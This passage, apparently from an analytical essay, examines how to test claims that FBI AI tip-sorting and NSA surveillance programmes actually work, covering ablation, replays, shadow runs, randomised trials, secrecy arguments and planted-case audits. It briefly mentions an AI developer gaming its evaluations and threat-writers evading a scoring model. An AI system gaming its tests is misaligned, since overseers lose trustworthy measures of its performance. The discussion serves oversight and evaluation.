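|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 2025 | YouTube threats, reported by Google | Patel says the FBI's software triaged the tip | Confirmed who and where he was | Deputies visited the same day |
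| Queens, 2025 | Instagram post, reported by Meta | Patel named no task that AI performed | Identified the student and his location | Police responded within about 12 minutes |
| Florida, 2026 | A man's plan to murder his ex-girlfriend, typed into ChatGPT | OpenAI's software detected the threat | Role not public | A report to the FBI led to his arrest |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI's software flagged them | Recommended calling the police | Managers only deleted the account |

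The Florida case comes from the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents. The case is a much clearer example of AI making the first discovery than either of Patel's. It also shows how closely the data and the AI can depend on each other, since the threat became evidence only because the suspect typed it into the company's own product.

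### What the FBI has offered in support

Patel also said that "AI was never used at the FBI till we got there". This is false. In September 2024, five months before he took office, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the deputy director, Paul Abbate, had described using AI to prioritise incoming tips. An older Justice Department inventory of AI uses describes a system that scored tips and put the highest-scoring first in the queue for human review. Documents described by FedScoop suggest that the FBI was already examining the tool in 2019 and 2020, and mention mistakes it could make. A later Justice Department inventory calls the use "Complaint lead value probability", which sounds like the lead value in Patel's op-ed.

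So the scoring probably isn't new, though Patel may have improved it. The transcripts, summaries and database matching may well be additions. If a score sped up the North Carolina tip, part of the credit may belong to a model his predecessors bought.

The best-supported claim in the op-ed is about fingerprints rather than tips. Some criminals cut or burn their fingertips to defeat fingerprint searches. Patel wrote that the automated system used to miss these altered prints, and that a new AI tool detected 34 people with them in 2025, leading to arrests. The old method is known and still available, so the FBI could run it on the same 34 sets of prints. If the old method failed on 30, the tool deserves credit for 30 matches, although detectives might have identified some of those people in another way.

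Other figures in the op-ed are harder to interpret. Patel credits a 30 per cent rise in missing children found "largely" to the bureau's improvements, without separating AI from extra staff, new priorities or a rise in reports. In March 2026, he told senators about four terrorist attacks that the FBI had stopped the previous December, and credited more agents and analysts, covert online platforms and biometrics (Sorace, 2026, *FBI director ticks off terror threats foiled by agents*). Biometric matching often uses machine learning, so AI may have played some part. The December attacks would have been natural cases to cite on the podcast two months later, but the coverage of his AI claims features school threats that technology companies had reported.

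Since then, officials have mostly talked about speed and scale. In September 2026 the FBI's new deputy director, Christopher Raia, said that AI was helping to identify threats and act on them faster, according to CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*. Casiano (2026) reported in *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* that the bureau had more than 140 uses of AI by October, but that count doesn't measure how well any of them works.

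### Removing the AI

Ablation means removing one component and measuring how much the result changes. For a tip line, a tester would sort the same tips with and without the AI's score and compare how long the serious ones waited. The tester could do much of this from the logs if they record when each tip arrived, its score and when somebody opened it.

The benefit would vary greatly from day to day. Abbate said that the FBI often received about 4,000 calls and emails a day, and had just passed 7,000 in a day for the first time. If examiners can open 200 tips an hour around the clock, or 4,800 a day, and tips arrive at a steady rate, then on a 4,000-tip day almost nothing waits and the order hardly matters. On a 7,000-tip day, 2,200 tips are still unopened at midnight, so a tip that arrives then waits 11 hours if examiners work in order of arrival. A good score would cut that wait to minutes.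 An 11-hour delay would probably have made no difference in North Carolina, but in Queens it would have lasted until long after school had finished. The size of the backlog on the days those two tips arrived is therefore the most useful fact the FBI hasn't published.

Patel told the podcast that if only humans looked at the tips, "we would never sift through them all". At ten minutes each, 4,000 tips would take 83 people working eight-hour shifts, so an all-human system would be expensive but not impossible. The AI also has to be compared with what the agency would really have done without it. Without a score, supervisors might have put every report from a large technology company at the front of the queue, including both of Patel's tips.

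Ablation gets harder when components depend on one another. An agency might write 10 useful reports a month with neither a new data source nor an AI search tool, 40 with only the data, 15 with only the AI, and 100 with both. The data alone add 30 reports and the AI alone adds 5. The other 55 of the 90 extra reports exist only because the agency has both. Officials defending the data and the AI could each claim those 55, and each would be right that the agency would lose them without their programme.

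Separating the AI's contribution from that of the data matters in the debate over Section 702. Before the law lapsed, Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* urged members of Congress to ask why the government needs Section 702 if it has AI and other surveillance tools, and what it can obtain only with the law. The AI may also depend on Section 702, because a model with little data to search may be of little use. An agency should test its analysis with and without the AI, in each case with and without Section 702 data, and publish all four results or at least show them to its overseers.

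### Replaying past cases

In a replay, testers give the system old tips as they stood on the day they arrived and see whether it ranks the ones that proved serious near the top. Replays are inexpensive, endanger nobody, and measure recall and precision on real tips. Testers can also compare versions of a model by replaying the same tips through each.

The main danger is that the model's training data already contains the answers. A language model trained in 2026 has probably been trained on news reports about Newell, and may rate his comments as dangerous because those reports covered his arrest. Suppose a replay contains 40 serious tips and the model ranks 36 of them high, for a recall of 90 per cent. If the press had covered 25 of the 40 before the model's training data ended, and the model caught all 25 but only 11 of the other 15, its recall on unfamiliar cases is 73 per cent. Testers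 can avoid this problem by using only cases that became public after the training data ended, or that never became public. Changing names and places helps less, because the model may recognise the rest of the story.

Testers running a replay also need to know which old tips were serious, and the records are often poor. If examiners dismissed a tip in 2023 and nothing happened, it counts as harmless, even if the writer gave up for reasons nobody knows. If police arrested the writer, nobody can say whether he would have attacked. Just Security argues that predictions about human behaviour therefore have no complete ground truth to test against. This objection is strong for a model that scores people's future dangerousness but weaker for one that sorts tips, because testers can check things like whether investigators found a weapon, a target or a credible plan.

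A model may also have been trained on the examiners' past decisions. It would then do well in a replay by reproducing those decisions, even where the examiners wrongly dismissed a tip.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the AI scores live tips alongside the existing process, but the staff don't see its scores, so their judgements remain independent. Because the tips are new, the model can't have learned their outcomes. Testers then compare when the staff opened each serious tip with when they would have opened it if they had followed the AI's ranking.

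The comparison can also help estimate how many serious tips both missed. Suppose the staff identify 28 serious tips, the AI identifies 30, and 25 are the same, making 33 in all. The AI caught 25 of the staff's 28, or 89 per cent. If its 30 are the same share of all serious tips, the total is about 34, so both missed about one. The true number missed is probably higher, because both tend to catch obvious threats and miss subtle ones. The estimate also requires investigators to follow up the tips that only the AI flagged, because otherwise the five that the staff overlooked would not be counted.

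If the AI flags a bomb threat at nine o'clock and the staff haven't opened it by ten, it would be wrong to leave it unopened for the sake of an experiment. A separate duty officer could see the highest scores and step in, recording the time and what the staff knew. The FBI already uses the AI, so the roles there would have to change. Some examiners could work through a sample of tips without scores while others handled the same tips in the normal way.

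Shadow running doesn't show what happens once people start using the tool. They may distrust accurate scores and ignore them, or trust inaccurate scores and act on them.

### Drawing lots

Random assignment measures how people use the tool. The agency randomly chooses which tips examiners see with an AI score, then compares how quickly and accurately they handle tips with and without one. Serious tips may be common enough for such a trial. If one tip in 200 describes a credible threat to life, an agency that receives 4,000 tips a day would get 600 of these in a month, or about 300 in each group. A trial of that size would easily detect a rise from 60 to 75 per cent in the share that examiners open within ten minutes.

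If the trial's scored and unscored tips share a queue, every tip that the AI moves up pushes an unscored tip down. The unscored tips then wait longer than they would have without any AI, and the trial exaggerates the benefit. Randomising whole shifts, or giving the groups separate queues and equal staff, avoids this. Withholding the scores also raises an ethical objection, but it's weaker if nobody has yet shown that the scores help, and the trial can stop as soon as the results are clear.

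Examiners who defer to the machine can spoil this test in a less obvious way. An examiner who sees a low score may skim the tip and close it, and the closure is then recorded as confirmation that the tip was harmless. The more examiners defer, the better the model appears to perform. Testers can measure deference by having examiners write down their own judgement of some tips before seeing the score, then counting how often they change it. Testers can also add invented tips with deliberately wrong scores. If examiners catch 95 per cent of serious invented tips when they see no score but only 70 per cent when the score is wrongly low, human review is a much weaker check than it sounds.

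### How long a result lasts

A finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next. A supplier may replace a language model several times a year, and a new version that writes better summaries may be worse at judging threats. An agency should rerun a fixed set of test cases after every change. It should also replace the set from time to time, because engineers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same cases will eventually have a model that does well on those cases but not necessarily on others.

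Threats change too, as plotters learn to word messages so that they score low and hoaxers use AI to write thousands of convincing false tips that bury a real one. Replays are the least able to detect this because they use past data. A continuous shadow test, or having examiners always read a small share of tips without any score, would show whether performance was slipping. Outside testers can find weaknesses before an attacker does by trying to write threats that the model will miss.

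### What official bodies have required

The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security came close to requiring such testing for the most consequential uses. Agencies had to test high-impact systems in realistic conditions, weigh the expected benefits against the risks, keep monitoring results and train staff not to trust the output blindly. The Trump administration has rescinded the framework, and by mid-2026, according to Just Security, agencies were still waiting for a replacement.

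Separate rules from the White House budget office require agencies to test much of the AI they use outside national security systems before deploying it, and to keep monitoring it afterward. The FBI's list of AI uses, published in January 2026, contained 50 entries, up from 19 a year earlier. Biometric Update counted nine high-impact uses among them, all in operation. None of the nine had completed the required risk steps, according to FedScoop, though agencies had until April to do so. FedScoop (2026) also reported that the FBI had approved 139 uses by August, and that its AI chief expected some of them to be high-impact. The next annual inventory should show whether testing has kept up with the approvals.

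In December 2024, the Justice Department's inspector general audited the FBI's adoption of AI and found a shortage of technical staff, ageing computer systems and difficulty finding out what AI was inside commercial products. A bureau that doesn't know which products contain AI can't run an ablation on them. The audit covered the bureau's readiness to use AI and its internal controls, but did not measure whether any tool found threats faster. It appeared before Patel took office, which is further evidence that the bureau already had AI when he arrived.

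Congress may add some requirements. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would order a review of AI in lethal targeting and require labels on AI outputs used in it. Other provisions cover guidance for AI agents, a review of how agencies label AI-produced intelligence, and advance notice to the committees about novel uses. A research test-bed at the NSA would let outside researchers test models for security weaknesses before release. None of the provisions described in the public section summaries would require an agency to show that a tool improves its results, though the classified annex might.

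Labels would help, because a reviewer can't measure the AI's contribution to a report without knowing which parts the AI wrote. But the committee could have asked for more. In the same document, it urges the director of national intelligence to apply the GAO's practices for gathering evidence and managing performance to security clearance processing, and it could have recommended them for the AI tools too.

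The Board missed an earlier opportunity to separate what a tool adds from what the data adds. Most of its large reviews concern powers to collect data, but XKEYSCORE searches data that the NSA already holds. In 2021 Travis LeBlanc published a partly redacted statement objecting to the Board's report on XKEYSCORE. He complained that it had not dealt properly with AI and machine learning or assessed how effective the tool was. The report is classified, so outsiders can't check his description. If he is right, the omission matters, because a review can accurately describe how a tool works and whether staff follow the rules without showing that anybody needs it.

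### When the model chooses what analysts read

A tip-scoring model changes the order in which examiners read tips, but they still read the originals. A large language model can choose, translate and summarise the documents and draft the conclusion. The analyst is then partly judging the model's account, which makes it much harder to credit the AI and the analyst separately.

Search is a good example. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, infers from heavily redacted documents that tools recently approved for the NSA and CIA work much like a modern search engine. As messages arrive, the software converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and stores the lists in an index. It converts an analyst's question the same way, retrieves the messages whose numbers are closest, and ranks them. On the open web, the retrieval step typically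 cuts millions of possible results to thousands. An analyst may read only the first 50, so she would miss a vital message ranked 3,000th. No count of missed flags will include that message, because no person or program marked it as harmless.

Errors compound from one stage to the next. Suppose the search retrieves 95 per cent of the important messages and ranks 90 per cent of those high enough for somebody to read. Summaries keep the important fact in 90 per cent of those, and translations get it right in 80 per cent of the remainder, the accuracy that Patel gives for the FBI's current models. If the errors are independent, the fact reaches the analyst 62 per cent of the time. An agency could make the system sound much more accurate by reporting each stage separately. Patel wrote that the bureau's linguists can concentrate on the 20 per cent that needs a human touch, but they can do this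 only if the software can identify which 20 per cent it got wrong.

Working without software may be worse, though. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, according to the op-ed, the FBI had more than 75 search warrant returns to review. One return can contain 180,000 messages, enough to occupy six or seven analysts for four or five weeks without a day off. If every return had been that large, reviewing them all would have taken one analyst, working every day, about 35 to 50 years. Without software, people would have left most of the messages unread, and a system that delivers 62 per cent of the important facts would be a great improvement.

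A fair test would therefore compare whole teams on whole tasks. Testers could give two matched groups of analysts the same large file of messages, with a plot hidden in it, and the same deadline. One group would use the language model and the other the agency's older tools, and the testers would score which plotters each group named and what it got wrong. They would need to repeat the test with several files, because a model can give substantially different answers to the same question. Analysts who know they are being tested may also check the model's work more carefully than they do in normal work, so the result would probably overstate how well analysts perform with the model.

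To judge whether the model helped in a real case, the reviewer needs records of the analyst's question, the documents the model retrieved, how it ranked them, the summary it wrote and which version of the model was used. Most older systems never had to keep these records. If the agency kept only the final report and the analyst's name, nobody can later tell whether the analyst or the model found the plot, or whether the model left out a message that would have revealed it a week earlier.

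## What can be inferred when the evidence stays secret

When an outsider asks for proof that a secret programme has stopped attacks, officials usually answer with some version of this argument:

1. The programme has had successes.
2. Describing them would show enemies how it works.
3. Overseers with security clearance have seen the details.
4. The public should therefore accept that it works.

The first three statements can be true while the fourth is false. The successes may have been minor, such as confirming a phone number, and the overseers may have checked whether the programme was lawful without asking whether anybody needed it. An official who sincerely believed in a useless programme would make the same argument, so an outsider learns very little from it.

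### "The programme has had successes"

The Obama administration's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata under Section 215* (2013), a white paper published two months after the first Snowden leak, made the official case for the phone records programme. It was careful about results, claiming mainly that analysis of the records "has generated and continues to generate investigative leads". Officials went further in person. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told congressional committees in 2013 that the programme had prevented attacks in the United States, according to CBS News' *Former NSA director would support ending phone data collection program*. Sean Joyce of the FBI told the House that "every tool is essential and vital", which can't be literally true if any two of the tools can replace each other.

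The history of another NSA programme is a better test of how reliable such statements are. Until 2011 the agency also collected records of Americans' emails in bulk, under court orders that generally lasted 90 days. The records included the sender, recipients, date and time, but not the text. Briefing papers prepared for Congress in December 2009 and February 2011 both described the email and phone programmes as "unique in that they can produce intelligence not otherwise available to NSA". The first paper called them "a vital capability", and the second "an important capability". Wyden, a Democratic senator on the intelligence committee, quoted the papers once the government had declassified them.

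Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall spent much of 2011 asking intelligence officials for evidence that the bulk email records programme worked. *Wyden, Udall Statement on the Disclosure of Bulk Email Records Collection Program* reports that the officials could not provide any, and that the NSA closed the programme that year. The senators said that the agencies had "significantly exaggerated" its effectiveness to Congress and the surveillance court. They accepted that the officials might have meant well, but concluded that overseers should not take such claims at face value, any more than they would from other parts of the government.

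The agencies' account differs slightly from the senators'. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Newly Declassified Documents Regarding the Now-Discontinued NSA Bulk Electronic Communications Metadata* (2014) credits the NSA's director, who ordered a review in 2011 and learned that the programme no longer met the agency's operational expectations. It also maintains that Congress was "kept fully apprised" of the programme's status. CBS News reported that Alexander said the programme "wasn't meeting what we needed" and that closing it would better protect privacy. The senators' questions may have prompted the review, so these accounts are compatible with theirs.

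The closure doesn't prove that the programme was worthless. An NSA inspector general's report, described in The Hill's *Docs*, found that other systems could meet some of the needs it was designed for. Edgar (2015) called its end "a bit mysterious" in *Bulk NSA Internet Program Shows the Complete Incoherence of Surveillance Law*. Michael Morell, formerly of the CIA, was still arguing in 2015 that the government should collect more email metadata (Nelson, 2015, *Ex-CIA Leader Endorses Freedom Act and Mass Collection of Email Metadata*).

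The claim that the programme was unique is much weaker. If other systems could do part of the job, at least some of the intelligence was available elsewhere. The NSA may have acquired those systems only after the briefings, but the second briefing took place in February 2011 and the agency had destroyed the records by that December. The phone programme had been vouched for in the same sentence, and three years later the Board could not find a case where it had made a concrete difference against a threat to the United States.

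### "Describing them would show enemies how it works"

Some details need protection, but officials have overestimated how much secrecy is necessary. In *Classified Declaration of Lt. Gen. Keith B. Alexander*, a 2007 court filing that the government released seven years later, Alexander (2014) wrote that officially confirming the NSA's metadata activities would have "exceptionally grave consequences for the national security". The government confirmed the phone programme in June 2013. By August it had published how many hops analysts could follow and roughly how many phone numbers they had searched in a year. Alexander later said officials had explained the programme poorly, and called for more transparency.

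This shows that officials can quickly revise their estimate of the harm from disclosure when disclosure might save a programme. In the summer of 2013 they publicly discussed four cases that they would presumably have refused to discuss in May. None of this shows that the leak was harmless, because if al-Qaeda changed its phones in response, the evidence is probably secret too.

Some details are also more dangerous to disclose than others. Naming the courier whose email the NSA was reading could lose the agency a source. Disclosing that the FBI already had a suspect's number three days before the NSA supplied it would usually do much less harm, and that fact is more useful for judging the claim. Officials who say they can't discuss successes are often treating both kinds of detail as equally sensitive.

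### "Overseers have seen the details"

The white paper noted that 14 judges of the surveillance court had approved the phone programme, first in 2006 and 34 more times since, and that every member of Congress could have learned about it. But the judges were deciding whether the collection was lawful, and only the government appeared before them. At the hearing on the Board's report, Senator Blumenthal complained that the judge who first approved the programme had not written an opinion explaining why.

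One-sided hearings make mistakes more likely. Patricia Wald, a Board member who had been a federal appeals judge for 20 years, told the Senate Judiciary Committee about the 33 opinions she wrote in one year of the 1980s. In seven of them, her court sent the case back because the lower court had not discussed an important legal point, even though both sides had lawyers.

The surveillance court also relied on false information. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton found that the court had been approving the phone programme based on a "flawed depiction" of how the NSA used the records. The agency had been checking the records daily against thousands of numbers that nobody had approved under the court's rules. The court renewed its orders about every 90 days, so roughly the first eleven approvals rested on the same mistake. The court's 35 approvals are therefore much weaker evidence than 35 independent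 reviews would be, just as the CIA did not independently confirm a claim about its prisoners by repeating it.

Overseers who had seen the details also disagreed. The leaders of the two intelligence committees defended the programme, but Wyden and Udall wrote in *Wyden, Udall Question the Value and Efficacy of Phone Records Collection* that, after years of examining it, they "respectfully but firmly" disagreed with how senior officials had described it. An outsider who wanted to defer to cleared overseers would have had to choose which ones to believe.

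### What silence shows

Agencies can release a success story when it suits them, so the absence of one is some evidence that a programme doesn't work. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a working programme would be to produce a convincing public case.

Suppose an outsider thinks a programme is equally likely to work or to be useless. Suppose also that officials could present a convincing case 60 per cent of the time if it works, and 5 per cent of the time if it is useless, through luck or generous description. If they present a case whenever they can, they will present none 40 per cent of the time for a working programme and 95 per cent of the time for a useless one. When they present none, the chance that the programme works falls from 50 per cent to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 30 per cent.

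If revealing secrets is so risky that even a working programme could show a case only 10 per cent of the time, an outsider who sees no case should put the probability that the programme works at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49 per cent. That is barely below the 50 per cent they started with. A cleared reviewer is in a much better position because an agency can show them a case at little risk.

| Who asks for a case | Chance that a working programme could show one | Chance that it works, after silence | Chance that it works, after a convincing case |
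|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewer | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Public, when release is fairly cheap | 60% | 30% | 92% |
| Public, when release is very costly | 10% | 49% | 67% |

The percentages in the second column are guesses, and choosing between them is the hardest part of using the table. The figure is higher when a vote on renewing a programme is due, because the agency then has a strong reason to disclose evidence even if doing so causes some harm. In June 2013, 26 senators asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, to show that bulk phone records had unique value. According to Wyden and Udall, the reply cited two cases in which the government could have obtained a court order or an emergency authorisation. Congress was openly debating whether to end the programme, so such a weak best case was quite informative. It was more informative than a refusal to answer, because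 the agencies had shown that they could release something.

A defender of the agencies could fairly argue that the published cases are weaker than the typical one, because the best cases are often the most sensitive. An agency has to keep a plot secret if it discovered the plot through a source it still uses, but it can describe one that involves a source it has already lost. For the phone records, this explanation turned out to be wrong. The Board read the files on all twelve cases the agencies had offered, and the eight unpublished cases were no better than the published ones.

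Poor record-keeping is another innocent explanation for silence, even towards cleared reviewers. The officials whom Wyden and Udall questioned in 2011 could have shown the two cleared senators nearly anything, so the table suggests that the email programme was almost certainly useless. But if the NSA had never tracked what happened to its email leads, it might have been unable to find a good case that did exist. If the chance that the NSA could show a good case from a working programme were 50 per cent instead of 95, its silence would leave a 34 per cent chance that the programme worked. Silence is harder to interpret when an agency doesn't measure its results, which is a reason for overseers to insist on the measurements.

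The FBI's claims about AI are harder to judge this way because its tip-sorting software doesn't depend on a renewal vote. Director Patel has less to gain from releasing a detailed case than the NSA had in 2013, so his failure to release one is weaker evidence. But the bureau would lose little by releasing the log for a closed case, so its silence about the log should count for more than its silence about how often the software misses a real threat.

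### Two judges, the same three cases

In December 2013 two federal judges ruled, eleven days apart, in lawsuits against the phone records programme. In *Klayman v. Obama*, Judge Richard Leon in Washington cited "the utter lack of evidence" that an attack had ever been prevented because searching the database was faster than other methods. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, in New York, Pauley (2013) wrote that the programme's effectiveness "cannot be seriously disputed". The government had given both courts declarations by the same two officials, Teresa Shea of the NSA and Robert Holley of the FBI, and both judges discussed the same three investigations.

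| Case | William Pauley's reading | Richard Leon's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Zazi, New York subway | The records supplied an unknown number for one of the conspirators | Nothing indicated that the number was immediately useful |
| Ouazzani, New York Stock Exchange | The NSA searched the records for connections, and three men were convicted | Holley did not claim that the search had found anything new |
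| Headley, Danish newspaper | The records helped to establish his foreign ties | The NSA apparently used them only after his arrest |

The judges agreed on nearly all of these facts. They disagreed partly because they applied different standards of value. Leon looked for an emergency in which speed had mattered, because the government's declarations kept stressing speed. Pauley asked only whether the programme had contributed to successes. When the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, argued that the NSA could have traced the same calls without a national database, he replied that the Supreme Court does not require the government to use the least intrusive method.

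They also placed the burden of proof on different sides. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and Leon held that collecting five years of everybody's phone records was probably a search. Courts normally require some suspicion of the person searched, but they make an exception for special needs, such as checking bags on the subway. In those cases a judge weighs the intrusion against the government's need and how well the search meets it. The government therefore needed evidence that the programme worked, and it had very little.

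Pauley held that there had been no search. He relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 decision that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. On that view the government had no search to justify. He discussed effectiveness only to explain why he would have refused to halt the programme even if the ACLU had a good legal case. A plaintiff seeking such an order, called a preliminary injunction, must show that it would serve the public interest, so any doubt about the programme's value counted against the ACLU.

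Pauley's other reason was deference, or giving weight to the executive's judgement on matters it knows better. He quoted the Supreme Court's remark that most federal judges don't begin the day with briefings on new threats. That is a good reason to accept officials' word on how dangerous al-Qaeda was, but a much weaker one for accepting their word on whether a particular search had helped in a finished investigation, because judges routinely establish facts of that kind.

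He also called giving examples "a dangerous stratagem", because it could reveal the agency's methods to enemies. He may have been right about the danger, but the remark makes his reasoning one-sided. Examples would count in the programme's favour, but their absence wouldn't count against it, so a judge's opinion of the programme couldn't fall whatever evidence the government gave or withheld.

Leon could draw an inference from the missing evidence because the government could have shown it to him in private. He noted that the government had not asked to do so, although officials were claiming in public that NSA surveillance had stopped 54 attacks. A month later the Board, which had seen classified material, confirmed his inference by describing the three investigations much as he had.

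In 2015 appeals courts set aside Leon's injunction and Pauley's dismissal of the ACLU's case, on grounds unrelated to the program's effectiveness. Leon took up his case again in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Klayman v. Obama* (2015), which cites the decision that set aside his injunction. The plaintiffs used Verizon Wireless, but the government had officially acknowledged an order only to a different part of Verizon, and the appeals judges held that the plaintiffs had not adequately shown that the NSA had collected their records. The Congressional Research Service's *What Does the Latest Court Ruling on NSA Telephone Metadata Program Mean?* notes that one of those judges foresaw obstacles even if the plaintiffs were allowed to seek more evidence, since they had to prove a fact that the government was entitled to keep secret.

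The burden of proof matters most when secrecy leaves the evidence near even, as in the table's bottom row. At 49 per cent, a judge will rule against a programme if the government must prove that it works, and uphold it if critics must prove that it doesn't. It seems fairer to put the burden on the agency, which has the evidence and chose to run the programme. The agency can reasonably object that it can't prove its case in public, but it can usually do so before a cleared judge or reviewer.

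### The insurance argument

Rachel Brand, one of the Board's two dissenters, had compared the phone records to an insurance policy, an answer to critics who point to the lack of foiled plots. She told the Senate hearing that the programme should be judged on whether it could prevent the next large attack, and that it clearly had the potential to. She added that quickly learning that a foreign plot had no American side might spare the government from grounding every aeroplane in the country. Morell was blunter in *Ex-CIA boss* (2014), saying the programme "only has to be successful once to be invaluable".

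The Board's chairman, David Medine, replied in The Washington Times (2014) that a strong showing of usefulness might have outweighed the harm to privacy, but the government had not produced one. The "mere possibility" that the records might be useful some day was not enough, he wrote, especially when subpoenas and national security letters were equally useful ways to get them. This objection applies particularly to Morell's version, which would justify collecting almost anything, since medical records or bank statements might also reveal a plot once.

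The best reply to Medine is that, as with Quiet Skies, a few years without a success are very weak evidence of whether a safeguard against a rare disaster works. If the phone records were decisive once every 50 years on average, there would be an 87 per cent chance of no decisive case in any particular seven-year period. Requiring a foiled plot as proof would lead the government to cancel nearly every policy of this kind, including the good ones. The reply has some technical support from a National Research Council panel. According to *Science panel* (2015), the panel found no software that could replace bulk collection when analysts need the past communications of someone they have only just begun to suspect, but it took no position on whether bulk collection was worthwhile.

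Whether the database is worth keeping as insurance depends on how likely it is to stop an attack that nothing else would. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a plot that would kill 1,000 people. If the database has a 1 in 50 chance of being what stops such a plot, it saves one life a year on average. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it saves one life every 20 years. People might reasonably accept the collection of everybody's phone records in the first case and reject it in the second. The programme's defenders did not publish an estimate of this chance.

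The Board's four triage cases give some evidence about the odds. They are close to the situation Brand wanted to insure against, and the records did not help disrupt an attack in any of them. But four cases are too few to rule out odds of 1 in 50, and Brand's example of the hijacker in San Diego is still a plausible case where the records might have mattered. I think Medine had the better argument about this programme, mainly because the government could get most of the same records in other ways.

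The argument is much weaker for AI tools than for data. A phone record that nobody stores can't be recovered after an attack, but an agency can install better search software later and run it on the records it already holds. Setting up the tool and training people to use it would take some days, which could matter during an emergency. That delay justifies having the software tested and ready, but not using it on everyone's messages in the meantime.

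### Whether overseers come to share the agency's view

The argument from secrecy depends on overseers staying independent after they have seen the secrets. They may not, because they get most of their information from the agency, spend years working with its staff and rarely hear from anyone arguing against it. They may also be blamed for the next attack if they end a programme, but will probably face no criticism for letting a useless one continue.

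This kind of capture is hard to tell from honest persuasion, because a sceptic who changes her mind after reading the files may have found them convincing. Comparing the same reviewers' verdicts on different programmes helps. The same five-member Board rejected the phone records programme and then found Section 702 valuable. Members who had adopted the agencies' views would probably have endorsed both programmes, and hostile members would have endorsed neither.

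The President's Review Group reported that the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, even though one of its five members, Morell, had been the CIA's acting director. Geoffrey Stone, a law professor in the group, wrote in *The NSA, the Metadata Program, and the FISC* (Stone, 2021) that he was surprised by the oversight arrangements he found inside the government. He thought the NSA's work was important to the country's safety, but also that it posed great dangers to American values and needed constant, rigorous review.

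Overseers' prior opinions may influence their conclusions more than the secret evidence does. All five members of the Board had the same access, yet they split along party lines on the phone records. The dissenters had worked in the Bush Justice Department, and one member of the majority worked for a privacy organisation. This suggests that whoever appoints the reviewers has considerable influence over the result, and that a unanimous finding deserves more weight from a mixed panel than from a panel of one party.

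Secrecy can also make independent overseers look as though they agree with the agency. When Blumenthal asked Medine whether the NSA had been collecting only 30 per cent of calls, and whether the government had misled the courts about it, Medine said he could not discuss it in public. Wyden and Udall spent much of 2011 challenging the email programme, but most Americans didn't know it existed until 2013. Anyone who took the intelligence committee's lack of public objections to mean that its members were satisfied would have been wrong.

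## Tests that measure performance without revealing the system

An overseer who distrusts an agency's success stories can test the tool herself by feeding it cases whose answers she already knows, checking a random sample of past results, or requiring the agency to record its predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. Each method produces a figure, such as the share of threats found, without revealing much about how the system works. If the two sides won't trust each other with the model or the test questions, cryptography and special hardware can sometimes make the test possible anyway. An agency can cheat on any of these tests or skew the results unintentionally.

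### Planted cases

In a planted-case test, people working for the overseer put realistic threats in front of a system and count how many it catches. American airports have a long public record of such tests, in which undercover testers try to get guns or simulated bombs past the screeners. John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, testified in *Frustrated Travelers* (2016) that his office had carried out eight such audits since 2004.

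The best known of these audits became public in 2015, when somebody leaked that screeners had missed 95 per cent of the forbidden items (Government Executive, *TSA Chief Notes Progress After January's Passenger Screening Debacle*, 2015). The TSA classifies such results as Secret, so Roth could not discuss the figure in public. But Roth could still tell a House committee that auditors without special training had run the tests at eight airports of different sizes, and that the results were "disappointing and troubling" at all of them (Roth, *TSA*, 2015). A trained attacker would probably do at least as well as these auditors.

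This kind of test measures the whole system, including the scanner, the procedures and the person watching the screen. The auditors don't need to know how the scanner works. The detection rate is still sensitive, and Roth thought the TSA was right to classify it. Two years later, in another leak, a source said that 80 per cent was in the "ballpark" of the new failure rate, according to *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017). That may have been an improvement, but the public doesn't know how many tests there were or whether they were equally hard.

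Planted cases are especially useful when real threats are rare. Twenty real plots are too few to measure a model's recall precisely, but an overseer can write 200 fake tips. If the model ranks 180 of them high, its recall on similar tips is probably between 85 and 94 per cent.

Staff can cheat most easily when they know a test is coming. In 2003 and 2004, officials at San Francisco's airport followed the inspector general's testers on surveillance cameras and on foot, then warned the screeners, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2006). In April 2006, a TSA official sent staff an email headed "Notice of Possible Security Test" that explained how the testers would work and what they looked like, according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009).

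GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes a good way to measure this kind of leak. The TSA had airport staff and headquarters staff each run the same tests, and GAO analysed about 15,600 of them from an 18-month period. For checked baggage, the two groups' results agreed well enough to meet the TSA's standard. At checkpoints, the airport teams consistently reported higher detection rates, by more than the standard allowed. One possible reason is that screeners could tell when a test was under way. GAO's staff saw the official in charge of testing standing at the checkpoint during a test, and a screener at another airport told them that colleagues often recognised tests because the team always used the same bag.

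A separate TSA office ran its tests more carefully. It told an airport's security director only just before the tests began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because news of the tests would spread. It also picked airports at random and wrote down in advance which results it would discard.

If one person or one language model writes all the fake tips used to test a tip line, the examiners may come to recognise the style. A supplier that sees the fake tips could also train its next model on them. Volkswagen built cars that detected emissions tests and cut their emissions during them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper on testing commercial AI, warns that an AI developer could game its tests by less sophisticated means.

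An agency can also hide a bad result. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the Department of Homeland Security raised the classification of a key finding from recent checkpoint tests to Top Secret and let only 13 people see it. None of the 13 led the TSA, which would have to fix the problem. Then-Secretary Kristi Noem testified that the department had already carried out all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this. Requiring overseers to announce the date of every test and whether the system met an agreed standard would make bad results harder to hide without revealing the weaknesses found.

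### Random samples

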